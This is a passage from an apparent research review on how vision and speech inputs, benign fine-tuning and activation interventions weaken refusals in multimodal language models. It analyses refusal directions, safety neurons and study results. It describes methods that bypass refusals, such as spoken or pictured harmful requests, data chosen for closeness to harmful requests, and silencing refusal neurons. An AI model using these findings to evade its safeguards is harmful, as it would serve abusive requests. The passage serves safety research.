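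Even then, a drop in refusals with images would be weaker evidence that unfamiliar inputs are the cause than the same drop in MiniGPT-4. An image activates the cross-attention layers, which were trained on about six billion image-text pairs before the engineers swapped in the instruction-tuned language model. These layers could have learned to comply with requests, or the later safety data could have taught them to refuse. *MMAligner* measured refusals in Llama 3.2 Vision, but any drop it found could come from what these layers learned, from unfamiliar inputs, or from both.

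*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how far an image can shift this model's moral choices. The study tested six models on dilemmas in which an action would save some people and sacrifice others, with ratios of lives saved to lives lost from 1:10 to 10:1. Each dilemma was presented as plain text, as a picture containing both the scene and the written description, or as a caption and transcript that the model had first produced from that picture.

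When the dilemma was presented as text, the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision chose to act with a probability of about 0.1 if ten people would die to save one, and about 0.6 if one would die to save ten. With the picture, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 whatever the ratio. The model had evidently read the numbers, because the researchers checked that every model could transcribe the text in the pictures with more than 95% similarity. For most models, decisions made from the captions were also close to those made from plain text.

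The study measured choices rather than refusals, and it can't show whether the new layers learned to ignore the numbers or the backbone failed to use them when they came from an image. But if Meta did keep the language model frozen, it still had the ability to weigh lives, and the image input kept that ability from affecting its choices.

LLaVA-v1.6-34B, from a family whose developers usually train the backbone, behaved differently. It chose to act with a probability near 0.1 when the dilemma was presented as text, but almost always when it was presented as a picture. A model that had learned to go along with any action proposed in an image prompt might well do this, while a frozen model might only become less sensitive. Because the two models differ in many other ways, comparing them can only suggest this explanation.

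### Phi-4-Multimodal

Microsoft calls the base language model of Phi-4-Multimodal "entirely frozen", but the system changes the backbone's computation whenever the input includes an image or speech. It has separate LoRA modules for vision and speech, and a router that turns on the right one for each kind of input. For an image prompt, each affected weight matrix works as

W = W₀ + I·BA, where I is 1 with an image and 0 with text alone

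When a user sends only text, Phi-4-Multimodal keeps both LoRA modules off and is identical to Phi-4-Mini, the 3.8-billion-parameter text model it is built on. As with a frozen backbone, the added training cannot have reduced its safety on text-only prompts. When there is an image, the LoRA update applies to the whole prompt, including the words of the question, so the model is closer to MiniGPT-v2.

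The modules are large for LoRA. The vision module has 370 million parameters and the speech module 460 million, about a tenth and an eighth of the backbone's size. They are easily large enough to learn behaviour that appears only with an image or a recording. Testing such a model only on written requests can't show whether multimodal training weakened its safety, because the weights changed by that training are off during the test.

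Phi-4-Multimodal also isn't a test of what happens when safety training covers only text, because the data used to train its vision LoRA included safety examples along with ordinary text instructions. If the model refuses harmful requests with images, those examples may be the reason.

Its vision training did include stages with the backbone fully frozen. The engineers trained only the connector in the first stage, trained the connector and image encoder in the second, and added LoRA in the third. Comparing refusals at the end of the second and third stages would keep the backbone and connector design the same. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the encoder and connector kept training in the third stage, and a model that has only learned to caption and read images may not answer requests at all. The speech system's transcription-only stage had this second problem in an extreme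 form.

### Spoken requests

The contrast is sharper for speech than for images. In *VoiceBench*, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2024) converted the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench to speech with Google's text-to-speech system and gave voice assistants both the text and spoken versions. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a stock list. The table gives refusal rates, in percent, for six of the systems.

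| System | Backbone | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription, then text model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 96.54 | 98.08 |
| DiVA | Llama-3-8B | 99.23 | 98.27 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Qwen-7B | 96.73 | 96.73 |
| LLaMA-Omni | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 98.46 | 11.35 |
| VITA | Mixtral-8x7B | 95.19 | 26.73 |
| Mini-Omni | Qwen2-0.5B | 86.35 | 37.12 |

The first system transcribes the speech and passes the words to an ordinary language model, so the backbone never receives audio vectors. The system refused slightly more spoken requests than written ones, so the recordings were clear enough to trigger refusals.

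LLaMA-Omni uses the same backbone, but its developers trained that backbone further to take speech directly. Its loss on text is −1.92 points, meaning it refused slightly more written requests than the original model, but its loss on speech is 87.11 points. The extra training did affect how it handled text. Its accuracy at following instructions about the format of a written answer was 45.4%, compared with 73.9% for the unmodified backbone. Yang, Ho and Lee (2025), in *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models*, take gaps of this kind between audio models and their backbones as a sign of catastrophic forgetting. In LLaMA-Omni, this forgetting damaged formatting on text but left nearly every refusal of a written request intact, so it does not seem to be what removed the refusals of speech.

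DiVA's backbone is probably frozen, though Chen and colleagues list only which language model it uses, not whether training changed it. Its text scores are consistent with a frozen backbone. It averaged 81.1 across all the tests on written prompts, almost the same as the unmodified Llama 3.1 model (81.4), while LLaMA-Omni averaged 74.3. DiVA's refusal rate fell by less than one point when the requests were spoken.

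Better speech understanding does not seem to explain why DiVA refused 98% of the time and LLaMA-Omni only 11%. DiVA did do better on spoken factual questions, but the two models scored 3.67 and 3.70 out of 5 for answer quality on open-ended spoken requests, and both did little better than guessing on spoken multiple-choice tests. DiVA had scored 63% and 77% on the written versions of those tests, so its refusals held up on speech even though much of its other ability did not.

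What the connector learns from may matter more here than whether the backbone is frozen. Llama 3's speech module, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, shows how. Meta's engineers froze the language model, gave it transcripts of spoken prompts, and recorded its answers. They then trained the encoder and connector so that the same model would give those answers to the recordings. If f is the language model, t a transcript, s the recording and Z(s) the vectors for it, the training minimises

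E[−log f(a | Z(s))], with each answer a drawn from f(a | t)

This average is smallest when the model responds to Z(s) exactly as it responds to t. If f is frozen and the match extends to harmful requests, the model also refuses Z(s) whenever it would refuse t. Visual instruction tuning instead trains the model to produce an answer that someone else wrote about the image, not to respond as it would have to text. DiVA's developers also trained it by distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. Distillation may explain its near-perfect refusal rate on speech as much as the frozen weights do.

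Meta's own safety results for the frozen speech model are reassuring but limited. The engineers played it recordings from MuTox, a set of safe and toxic utterances in 21 languages, and checked its replies for toxic language with a classifier. In English, the 8-billion-parameter version gave a toxic reply to a safe prompt 0.84% of the time, compared with 1.44% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Across all the languages, the rate was 2.31% for Meta's model and 2.06% for Gemini. However, a model can explain how to commit a crime without using toxic language. The results also include no written versions of the prompts, so they don't show how much safety the model loses when a prompt is spoken instead of written.

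Freezing isn't necessary for keeping refusals on speech, either. Qwen2-Audio, which *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* lists among models that generally require changes to the backbone, refused exactly the same share of spoken requests as written ones. Audio vectors alone don't switch refusal off, since DiVA and Qwen2-Audio both receive them and still refuse. The out-of-distribution view can explain this only if training brought harmful speech close enough to harmful text for refusal to carry over in those two models, but not in LLaMA-Omni, whose backbone refused just as well.

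## Does changing more weights lose more safety?

If changing the backbone's weights causes the loss of safety, larger changes should cause larger losses, so full fine-tuning should do more damage than LoRA, and LoRA more than leaving the backbone frozen. The models that Li, Guo and colleagues tested follow this order when the loss is measured in percentage points, and harmful pictures reduced safety slightly more in the fully fine-tuned LLaVA than in the LoRA-tuned MiniGPT-v2. But those models also differ in backbone, connector and training data. A fairer test would tune the same backbone on the same dataset, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA.

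### The same data with LoRA and full fine-tuning

Zong and colleagues made that comparison for LLaVA-1.5 and found the opposite order. They gave text-only requests to the LoRA and fully fine-tuned versions, and to the versions retrained without the flagged harmful samples. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each version answered.

| Model and test | Full | LoRA | Full, cleaned data | LoRA, cleaned data |
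|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AdvBench | 6.45 | 10.62 | 5.77 | 5.96 |
| 7B, AdvBench with added demand | 78.27 | 82.31 | 73.27 | 75.96 |
| 7B, XSTest unsafe | 26.50 | 31.00 | 22.50 | 21.50 |
| 13B, AdvBench | 2.12 | 4.42 | 1.73 | 0.96 |
| 13B, AdvBench with added demand | 74.23 | 82.69 | 63.46 | 63.27 |
| 13B, XSTest unsafe | 10.00 | 14.50 | 6.50 | 10.50 |

On the original data, LoRA was less safe in all six comparisons, by 4.7 points on average. On the cleaned data, the average gap was 0.8 points, and LoRA was safer in three of the six.

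Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA absorbed more from the harmful samples because it learns more effectively than full fine-tuning from a small number of examples. The results for the cleaned models fit this explanation, but the evidence is weak. Each figure comes from a single training run, and on XSTest the 13B LoRA model still answered eight more unsafe questions than the fully fine-tuned one after cleaning.

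Learning rate could also explain part of the gap. Developers usually train LoRA at a higher rate than full fine-tuning. When Zong and colleagues later tuned the same models on safety data, they used a rate 20 times higher for LoRA (2 × 10⁻⁴) than for full fine-tuning (1 × 10⁻⁵). The two rates aren't directly comparable, because LoRA multiplies two trained matrices. But if LLaVA's original training had a similar difference, the LoRA version's weights may have moved further from Vicuna's than the fully fine-tuned version's did, even though LoRA trains far fewer numbers. Qi and colleagues' text experiments showed that such settings can strongly affect how much safety a model loses.

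The order also changes when the test includes images. On FigStep's pictures of written requests, Llama Guard judged 83.5% of the 7B LoRA model's replies harmful, compared with 88.8% for the fully fine-tuned model. For the 13B models, the figures were 87.2% and 88.1%. All four models fail so often on FigStep that it barely distinguishes them. Still, whether the 7B LoRA model looks safer than the fully fine-tuned one depends on whether the harmful request arrives as text or as a picture, so the results from Zong's group and Li's group don't really contradict each other.

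### Why the number of trained weights predicts so little

A very small update can remove a behaviour completely. Suppose one layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and the model refuses more readily the further the output Wh lies along a direction w of length 1. The layer's contribution to refusal is then w·(Wh). The smallest possible LoRA update has rank 1 and adds a single product of two vectors, abᵀ, to the matrix. It changes the contribution to refusal by

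(w·a)(b·h)

Suppose a layer with weight matrix W contributes w·(Wh) to refusal on input h, where w is a unit vector. Adding the matrix abᵀ to W, with a = −w and b = Wᵀw, changes that contribution by −w·(Wh), which cancels it for every input. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, this update uses 8,192 numbers. Full fine-tuning could change all 17 million entries of W and leave refusal unchanged, provided that every column of the change were perpendicular to w.

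The factor b·h also determines which inputs the update affects. If b points in a direction that vectors from image prompts share and those from text prompts lack, the update weakens refusal only when the prompt includes an image. Neither factor can be worked out from a parameter count. The algebra shows only what a small change could do, because real models spread refusal over many layers and ordinary training isn't designed to find an update that cancels it.

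Experiments that train models to refuse harmful requests suggest that small updates are enough in practice to make them safer. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found that rank-1 LoRA made reasoning models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and preserved more of their reasoning ability. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the changes from full fine-tuning had a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers, so they were spread over roughly that many directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman warn that LoRA's advantage is specific to this setting and shouldn't be assumed when tuning an already safe model for a new task.

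Measuring how far the weights move doesn't solve the problem either. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained text models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe responses. In most layers, LoRA moved the weights further than full fine-tuning (measured by the square root of the summed squared changes). Both methods cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 18.3% to below 1%. But LoRA lowered the model's MMLU score only from 54.5% to 53.5%, while full fine-tuning lowered it to 9.3%, apparently because the model had started refusing harmless questions.

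Mou and colleagues attribute the difference to the input directions each update responded to. The LoRA update responded mainly to directions that the original weights used little, with an overlap below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 for full fine-tuning. The term b·h in the formula above would then be small for ordinary inputs even when the update was large. This is only indirect evidence about multimodal training, because the models were text-only and the training added refusals instead of weakening them.

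Where the change happens matters as well. When Lee, Kim and colleagues adapted Llama-2-7B-Chat to images, its internal vectors stayed close to the original model's in the early layers. Their similarity to the originals fell to about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14 and about 0.2 in the deepest layers. Yet freezing layers 15 to 31, where the vectors had diverged most, helped less than freezing layers 6 to 14. (Differences accumulate from layer to layer, so a low similarity deep in the network doesn't show that the weights there changed most.)

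Training can weaken safety even without changing any of the model's own weights. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) compares four methods of tuning four text chat models on ordinary conversations. Prompt-tuning and P-tuning leave the model frozen and learn only extra vectors that go into the prompt. The other two methods are LoRA and IA³, which learns factors that scale some of the model's internal vectors. On 330 harmful requests, the prompt methods tended to reduce safety, while LoRA and IA³ more often preserved or slightly improved it. Learned prompt vectors are much like a connector's output, so these results make it more plausible that a connector could weaken refusals in a frozen backbone.

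Across all 235 tuned models, safety fell by an average of 2.58 points on a 100-point scale, which was not statistically significant. Of the four base models, only Gemma had a significant average decline. Taraghi and colleagues also found little difference in safety between learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 1 × 10⁻³. But they had first excluded 29 models that no longer produced valid output or coherent conversation, and high learning rates were a common cause of the invalid output. Their comparison may therefore miss the cases where learning rate did the most damage.

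### More rank and harmful data

Damage rises most clearly with the size of an update in a study that used deliberately harmful training data. For *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) built about 1,800 examples that pair a photograph of a face with a leading question and a racist or otherwise stereotyped answer. They trained Gemma3-4B, a Google vision-language model, on 1,500 of these examples with LoRA ranks from 8 to 256.

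Gulati and Raval then asked the models about unrelated subjects, using 150 text prompts and 250 ordinary questions about images. They collected three replies to each prompt. Another model scored each reply from 0 (no misalignment) to 100, and they kept the worst of the three scores.

| LoRA rank | Text only | With images |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.19 | 39.12 |
| 128 | 41.19 | 70.71 |

The original model scored 1.37 with images. Scores rose with every increase in rank on both tests, but with images the rise from rank 128 to 256 was less than one point (to 71.38), which is within the margin of error. Averaging the three replies instead of keeping the worst gave lower scores, such as 55.23 with images at rank 128, but the same trends.

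These results are weak evidence of whether harmless visual training erodes refusals. The training answers were harmful, so a higher score partly reflects how well the model learned them, and a higher rank gives it more capacity to learn. The test prompts were also ordinary questions, so the scores measure how often harmful content appeared unprompted, not how often the models answered requests they should have refused. The scores may also include some vision errors. One tuned model described a skydiving scene unrelated to the picture, and the judge gave the answer a score of 95.

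Raising the rank in this experiment probably also moved the weights further at each step, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having more trainable directions from the effect of larger steps. LoRA usually multiplies BA by a scaling factor α/r, where r is the rank. Gulati and Raval set α equal to r, which fixes the factor at 1, and used the same learning rate throughout. A rank-256 update therefore added up 32 times as many components as a rank-8 update, without scaling down the sum. The adapters also covered the vision part of the model, so some of the change was outside the backbone.

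The gap between text and image results is more useful here. At rank 8, the model's score with images rose from 1 to 39, but a developer who tested only with text would have found it as well behaved as before. The two tests used different prompts, which may explain some of the gap. But every training example included an image, and the small update seems to have tied what the model learned to that format. At rank 128, the behaviour also appeared with text alone. A habit of compliance learned from harmless visual data could likewise show up in text-only tests only once the update was large enough.

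Gulati and Raval report the same score, 39.12 ± 1.51, for rank 8 with entirely harmful data and for rank 128 with 10% harmful data. An exact match is possible but unlikely, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

### Harmless speech data

In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) avoided the problem of harmful training data by tuning models on harmless spoken questions and answers. They froze the audio encoders of three models that already accepted speech (Kimi-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni) and tuned the backbones with LoRA. The main dataset, SD-QA, has 6,083 recordings of factual questions, such as when the polio vaccine was developed, in 11 regional accents of English.

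The researchers wanted to know which harmless recordings do most damage. They used an encoder to turn every harmless recording i and every harmful request j into vectors e, and measured how close each recording came to the nearest harmful request:

d(i) = min over j of [1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)]

They then trained on the recordings with the smallest d. What counted as "close" depended on the encoder. One encoder compared only the words, one mainly the sound of the voice, and one both. The researchers also used each model's own encoder. They tested the tuned models on the 520 AdvBench requests, converted to speech. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, after training on a quarter of SD-QA.

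| Model | Before training | Random quarter | Closest by words | Closest by sound | Closest by both | Closest by own encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62 | 5.38 | 87.12 | 34.62 | 33.08 | 58.08 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69 | 13.85 | 20.19 | 2.88 | 21.35 | 14.81 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19 | 5.19 | 9.42 | 23.46 | 30.09 | 30.09 |

(For Qwen2.5-Omni, the last two methods use the same encoder.)

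Within each row, LoRA trained the same number of weights for the same number of steps, but Kimi-Audio's attack success rate ranged from 5.38% to 87.12% depending only on which harmless recordings were used. Training on more recordings didn't reliably raise the rate either. When Roh and colleagues enlarged Kimi-Audio's word-based selection from a quarter of the dataset to a half and then three quarters, the rate fell from 87.12% to 27.50% and then 16.92%. The larger selections included recordings further from the harmful requests, which may have diluted the effect. With random selections, Audio Flamingo 3's rate rose as the data grew (13.85%, 18.27% and 24.62%), which fits the simple prediction.

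The 87.12% figure is also the most extreme result in the study, and it doesn't look robust. On SafetyBench, another set of harmful requests, the same tuned model's rate rose only from 14.16% to 26.30%. When the researchers added café noise to the same training recordings, the AdvBench rate after training was 0.96%, lower than before training. With traffic noise, it was 18.46%. The noise may have made the recordings less similar to the harmful requests, which were all spoken in one synthetic voice. It's also possible that this model's results vary a lot from run to run, since the study reports only one figure for each condition.

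Roh and colleagues argue that a model's architecture determines whether words or sounds matter more, but their training settings varied along with the architecture. They trained Kimi-Audio at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for five epochs (passes through the data), and Audio Flamingo 3 at one-tenth of that rate for three epochs. Both used rank 16. Kimi-Audio's larger loss of safety could therefore come from the higher learning rate and extra epochs rather than the way it processes sound.

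The content of the training answers also mattered. Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni were also trained on MELD, a dataset whose answers include written-out reasoning, and their AdvBench rates rose by less than one point. In one reply, Qwen2.5-Omni began to comply with a harmful request but changed course during its reasoning.

To find out whether speech itself caused the damage, the researchers trained two of the models on transcripts of the recordings, with the same LoRA settings and number of steps. They left out Kimi-Audio because its training code doesn't accept text alone. Audio training did more harm than text training to only one of the two models. With the quarter of the data closest by words, Audio Flamingo 3's attack success rate rose to 20.19% after audio training but fell to 2.12% after text training. Qwen2.5-Omni's rose to 9.42% after audio training and to 16.35% after text training.

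A habit of complying with speech could explain Audio Flamingo 3's result, because only training on the audio version of the data taught it to answer spoken questions. It can't explain the result for Qwen2.5-Omni, which lost more safety after training on written questions. Roh and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-Omni represents speech and text more similarly than Audio Flamingo 3 does, so training on either affects both. That is plausible, but two models are too few to establish it.

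### Detecting harm without refusing

Roh and colleagues conclude that the tuned models still detect harmful requests but no longer refuse them. For each backbone layer, they took the average internal vector for requests the original model had refused and subtracted the average for requests it had answered. They measured how far the tuned models' vectors lay along the resulting direction. In Audio Flamingo 3, the value at layer 26 fell from about 186 to 34 after training on the closest quarter of the recordings, and to 8 after training on three quarters. After text training on the same quarter, both the value and the model's refusals stayed near their original levels.

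The measurement is less convincing for Qwen2.5-Omni. The original model had answered only one of the 520 requests, so one side of the comparison has only one example. The value fell from about 310 to 37 after audio training and to 42 after text training, even though text training led to more harmful replies. Despite the drop of nearly 90%, the audio-trained model gave harmful replies to fewer than one in ten requests.

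A weaker refusal signal doesn't by itself show that the model can still detect harmful requests. Roh and colleagues point out that the frozen encoders produce the same vectors as before, but those vectors carry the words and the voice. The backbone, which training changed, may be the part that recognizes the words as harmful.

Better evidence comes from a system message telling the models to refuse harmful requests. After Kimi-Audio was trained on MMSU, another harmless dataset, the message cut its AdvBench rate from 65.58% to zero, and the effect on the other two models was nearly as large. A model that could no longer recognise harm shouldn't be able to follow this instruction unless it refused everything. The researchers tried the message only on harmful requests, so blanket refusal remains possible. General damage is an unlikely explanation for the lost refusals, since accuracy on spoken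 reasoning questions fell by only 5.3 points in Kimi-Audio and 4.0 in Audio Flamingo 3, and rose slightly in Qwen2.5-Omni.

### What a frozen encoder isolates

These experiments changed only the backbone's LoRA weights, so each spoken request reached the backbone as exactly the same vectors before and after training. Training therefore didn't make the speech less familiar to the model. Any real increase in harmful replies must come from the changed weights. This is good evidence that harmless multimodal training can weaken refusals in a model that already had them.

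Roh and colleagues' experiment doesn't show why a text backbone loses safety when it first becomes multimodal, because all three models could already understand speech. Before the extra training, they gave harmful replies to fewer than 8% of the spoken AdvBench requests, so refusal had largely carried over from text to speech, whatever methods their developers had used. Roh and colleagues assume that this refusal came from text safety training alone, without spoken examples, but they didn't compare the models with their original text backbones.

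Freezing the encoder also doesn't distinguish forgetting from a habit of complying, since both involve the backbone's weights. Roh and colleagues tested only spoken requests, but written harmful requests would have helped. If the audio-trained models had also answered those more often, the damage would look general, and if they had kept refusing them, it would look tied to speech.

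## Is the refusal mechanism still there when an image is present?

Retraining experiments suggest that a text model can keep its refusal mechanism but not use it. To test whether this also happens when a multimodal model receives an image, researchers find the internal activity that occurs when the model refuses text requests, then change that activity while the model processes the image.

### Finding a mechanism and testing it

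The search usually starts with a refusal direction r, much like the one Roh and colleagues computed for their audio models. With h as a layer's vector at the last position of the prompt,

r = mean of h over harmful requests the model refused − mean of h over harmless requests it answered

On its own r proves little, because harmful requests also differ from harmless ones in topic and wording, and r captures those differences too.

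An intervention is a stronger test. The researcher adds a multiple of r to h, or removes the part of h that lies along r, then runs the remaining layers and checks whether the reply changes. Activation patching works on smaller parts of the model. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) describes it as replacing an internal activation with its value from a counterfactual run, such as one where the request was harmless. If the refusal disappears, that activation was helping to cause it.

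Any large change can disrupt a reply, so these tests need a comparison with an equally large change in another direction. Even then, if adding r produces a refusal, this shows only that the later layers can still turn the signal into a refusal. The earlier layers may have stopped producing the signal.

### The same request as text and as a picture

*MMAligner* took 972 harmful requests from eight categories of MM-SafetyBench, each in a text version and an image version. In the paper's examples of the image version, the picture has the name of an activity written at the bottom, and the text asks for steps to perform "this activity". The table gives refusal rates in percent.

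| Model | Text only | With image | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.56 | 0.62 | 40.94 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.35 | 4.01 | 26.34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.00 | 49.79 | 32.21 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 76.23 | 49.28 | 26.95 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.02 | 57.00 | 26.02 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.03 | 46.91 | 22.12 |

Llama 3.2 Vision is the most interesting case for the dispute over causes because Meta very probably kept its language model frozen. If so, overwritten backbone weights can't explain its 27-point drop, which is about as large as LLaVA-NeXT's.

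The exact sizes are less certain than they appear in the table. *MMAligner* later tested the same undefended models on 772 of the 972 requests with images, and LLaVA refused 196 of them (25.39%). In the table, it refused only 6 of the full 972, so the scoring or the prompts must have changed between the two tests. In the later test, Qwen2.5-VL refused 36.53%, Llama refused 61.25%, and LLaVA-NeXT refused 29.15%, almost the same as LLaVA-NeXT's rate on text in the table.

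The two versions of a request must also ask for the same thing, or the drop could reflect a vaguer request. *MMAligner* had GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash compare each pair, and they judged 97% and 98% of the harmful pairs equivalent. But the judge instructions printed in the appendix include only the text part of the image version. When that text says "this activity" and the image names the activity, a judge can't tell what it is without the image. Unless the judges also received the images, their verdicts are very weak evidence that the pairs are equivalent.

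*MMAligner*'s finding that most non-refusals engaged with the harmful request is more convincing. For LLaVA-NeXT, however, only 25% of non-refusals fully addressed the request, and another 69% partly addressed it. Each model failed to refuse hundreds of requests, but the percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of replies out of those totals, so this check probably used a much smaller sample.

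### Pushing harmless requests into refusal

*MMAligner* then computed a refusal direction in each of the four open models using only text, scaled it to length 1 (written d below), and used it at the layer where harmful and harmless text requests differed most.

Next it measured how far a harmless request has to move along d before the model refuses it. The search replaced h with

h + m·d

and adjusted m, repeatedly halving the range of possible values, to find the smallest push that turned an answer into a refusal. It did this for 20 harmless requests and took the median push as the threshold, τ. Text requests and requests with images each got their own τ.

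As a control, *MMAligner* took 50 harmless requests with images for each model and pushed them by the same distance τ in three directions. The table gives the percentage that each model then refused.

| Direction of the push | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards refusal (+d) | 78 | 68 | 92 | 82 |
| Opposite (−d) | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| At right angles to d | 4 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

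The numbers in the top row are high partly because the search chose τ as a push that produces refusals. The search could not guarantee that a direction computed only from text would produce refusals of requests with images, but the direction did so in all four models, including LLaVA-1.5, which had refused almost no harmful requests with images. The other two rows show that the size of the push alone was not enough to produce refusals. However, the right-angle control is a lenient test, because most arbitrary directions in a space of several thousand dimensions have little effect on the reply.

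*MMAligner* also measured the share of harmful requests that lay beyond the threshold without any push. For Qwen2.5-VL the share was 91.56% with text and 42.59% with images, and for Llama 3.2 Vision it was 88.99% and 51.85%. For the two LLaVA models it fell from about 32% with text to almost zero with images. These shares roughly follow the refusal rates, so position along d does seem to matter for behaviour.

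### Intact but bypassed?

*MMAligner* concludes that the safety mechanism learned from text persists, and that harmful requests with images end up on the wrong side of its boundary. The pushes are good evidence against complete erasure, but much weaker evidence for the rest of this conclusion.

The baseline is the finished multimodal model, not its backbone. LLaVA-1.5 refused only 41.56% of the text requests, and *MMAligner* didn't test Vicuna on them, so it's unclear how many refusals visual training had already removed. Both d and τ also come from the tuned weights. If training had halved the strength of the original mechanism, the method would have found the weakened mechanism and compared images against it. Running the same search on Vicuna would show whether the threshold had moved.

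Separate thresholds for text and images also change the meaning of "bypassed". For a request with an image, *MMAligner* measures position from the average harmless request with an image, μ, and counts the request as inside the boundary if

(h − μ)·d > τ

A uniform shift, the kind that CMRM is designed to undo, can't explain the result. If images added the same vector v to every request, h and μ would both move by v, h − μ would stay the same, and no request would cross the boundary. So either harmful requests have moved closer to harmless ones, or τ has grown.

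Suppose harmful text requests lie 10 units beyond harmless ones and the refusal threshold is 8. If images reduce that distance to 5, the refusal mechanism works as before, but the signal is too weak to trigger it. If the distance stays at 10 and the threshold rises to 12, the mechanism itself has become harder to trigger. In both cases, harmful requests would no longer cross the threshold. *MMAligner*'s plots show harmful and harmless requests much closer together with images, which suggests a weaker signal and resembles the mixing that Zou and colleagues found with their probes.

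The layer where the push is added also limits the test. *MMAligner* applied it at layer 23 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5, 29 of 32 in LLaVA-NeXT, 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL and 30 of 40 in Llama 3.2 Vision. In LLaVA-NeXT, it therefore tested only the last few layers. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that another model, LLaVA-OneVision, starts to separate harmful from harmless content at about layer 16 and separates them most clearly at layer 17. If images disrupt processing that early, a push near the output skips the disrupted layers. The test can show that the model still refuses when pushed, but not why the harmful input failed to trigger a refusal.

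A learned tendency to answer would give the same result, since a large enough push would overcome it. So the pushes are evidence that the refusal mechanism wasn't erased, but they don't show whether safety fails because the inputs are unfamiliar or because the model learned to answer.

The idea that images slip past a boundary doesn't fully explain results from newer models. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* had Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 caption safe and unsafe pictures while amplifying the existing component of h along a refusal direction derived from text. At most layers, this made the models refuse unsafe pictures more often than safe ones, so the direction carries over to images in these models too. But at one layer of Gemma 3, it made the model refuse 96.4% of the safe pictures.

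The reason was that Gemma 3's vectors for pictures already pointed towards refusal, whatever the pictures showed, yet without the intervention the model still captioned them normally. A position along the refusal direction found from text therefore can't mean the same thing with an image as without one. When the researchers subtracted the average vector for plain, randomly coloured images, the vectors for unsafe pictures moved towards those for text requests that the model refused, and the vectors for safe pictures moved towards those for requests it accepted. The picture vectors did contain information about harm, but a larger component shared by all images had obscured it.

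Models can also refuse when an image is present without researchers altering their activations. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) told three models, including LLaVA-1.6, to decline harmless questions about pictures if the answer was uncertain or not visible. The models then declined some questions they had answered before, although the picture still influenced their output. Weakening the internal activity associated with declining restored answers. The experiment shows that words in the prompt can trigger a working form of refusal while an image is present, although caution about an unclear picture is not the same as refusing to help with a crime.

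### Text neurons and visual neurons

A direction like d combines thousands of numbers, so it can't show which parts of the model produce a refusal. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues searched ten models for individual neurons that produce refusals. A neuron here is one number computed at one place in a layer, and each model has about a million candidates.

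They first used simple classifiers to find neurons whose values differed between harmful requests the model refused and harmless ones it answered. They ranked the roughly 2,000 candidates in each model and tested the highest-ranked. To test a neuron, they fixed it at its average value for harmless requests and measured how much this lowered the probability of opening with a refusal, averaged over 250 harmful requests. A neuron passed if the drop was significantly larger than for 300 control neurons. Because other neurons can take over when one stops working, they then silenced the neurons that had passed and repeated the search twice. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons.

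Silencing these text neurons together reduced refusals of new harmful text requests by 9 to 33 points when the requests resembled those used in the search, and by 2 to 21 points on a different set. Scores on MMLU barely changed in the seven models tested, so general damage to the models doesn't explain the drop in refusals.

For images, Li and colleagues ran the search on 2,417 harmful pictures, mostly real photographs, and as many safe ones. They paired every picture with the same neutral request for the steps of the activity shown, so only the picture could reveal harm. They also searched one more type of component than they had for text. They found between 48 and 130 text neurons per model, but at most nine visual ones.

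They then tested both sets on other harmful pictures with the same neutral question. The table shows the percentage of these requests each model refused.

| Model | Text neurons | Visual neurons | Unchanged model | Text neurons silenced | Visual neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 1 | 62.1 | 37.6 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 | 4 | 56.3 | 30.0 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 | 3 | 89.2 | 74.7 | 96.2 |
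| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 | 1 | 88.7 | 63.1 | 94.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 9 | 93.4 | 60.7 | 94.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130 | 8 | 50.8 | 41.6 | 56.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 | 5 | 57.8 | 44.2 | 55.7 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 | 9 | 55.4 | 31.1 | 48.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 123 | 0 | 89.1 | 62.7 | – |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 | 0 | 10.4 | 10.6 | – |

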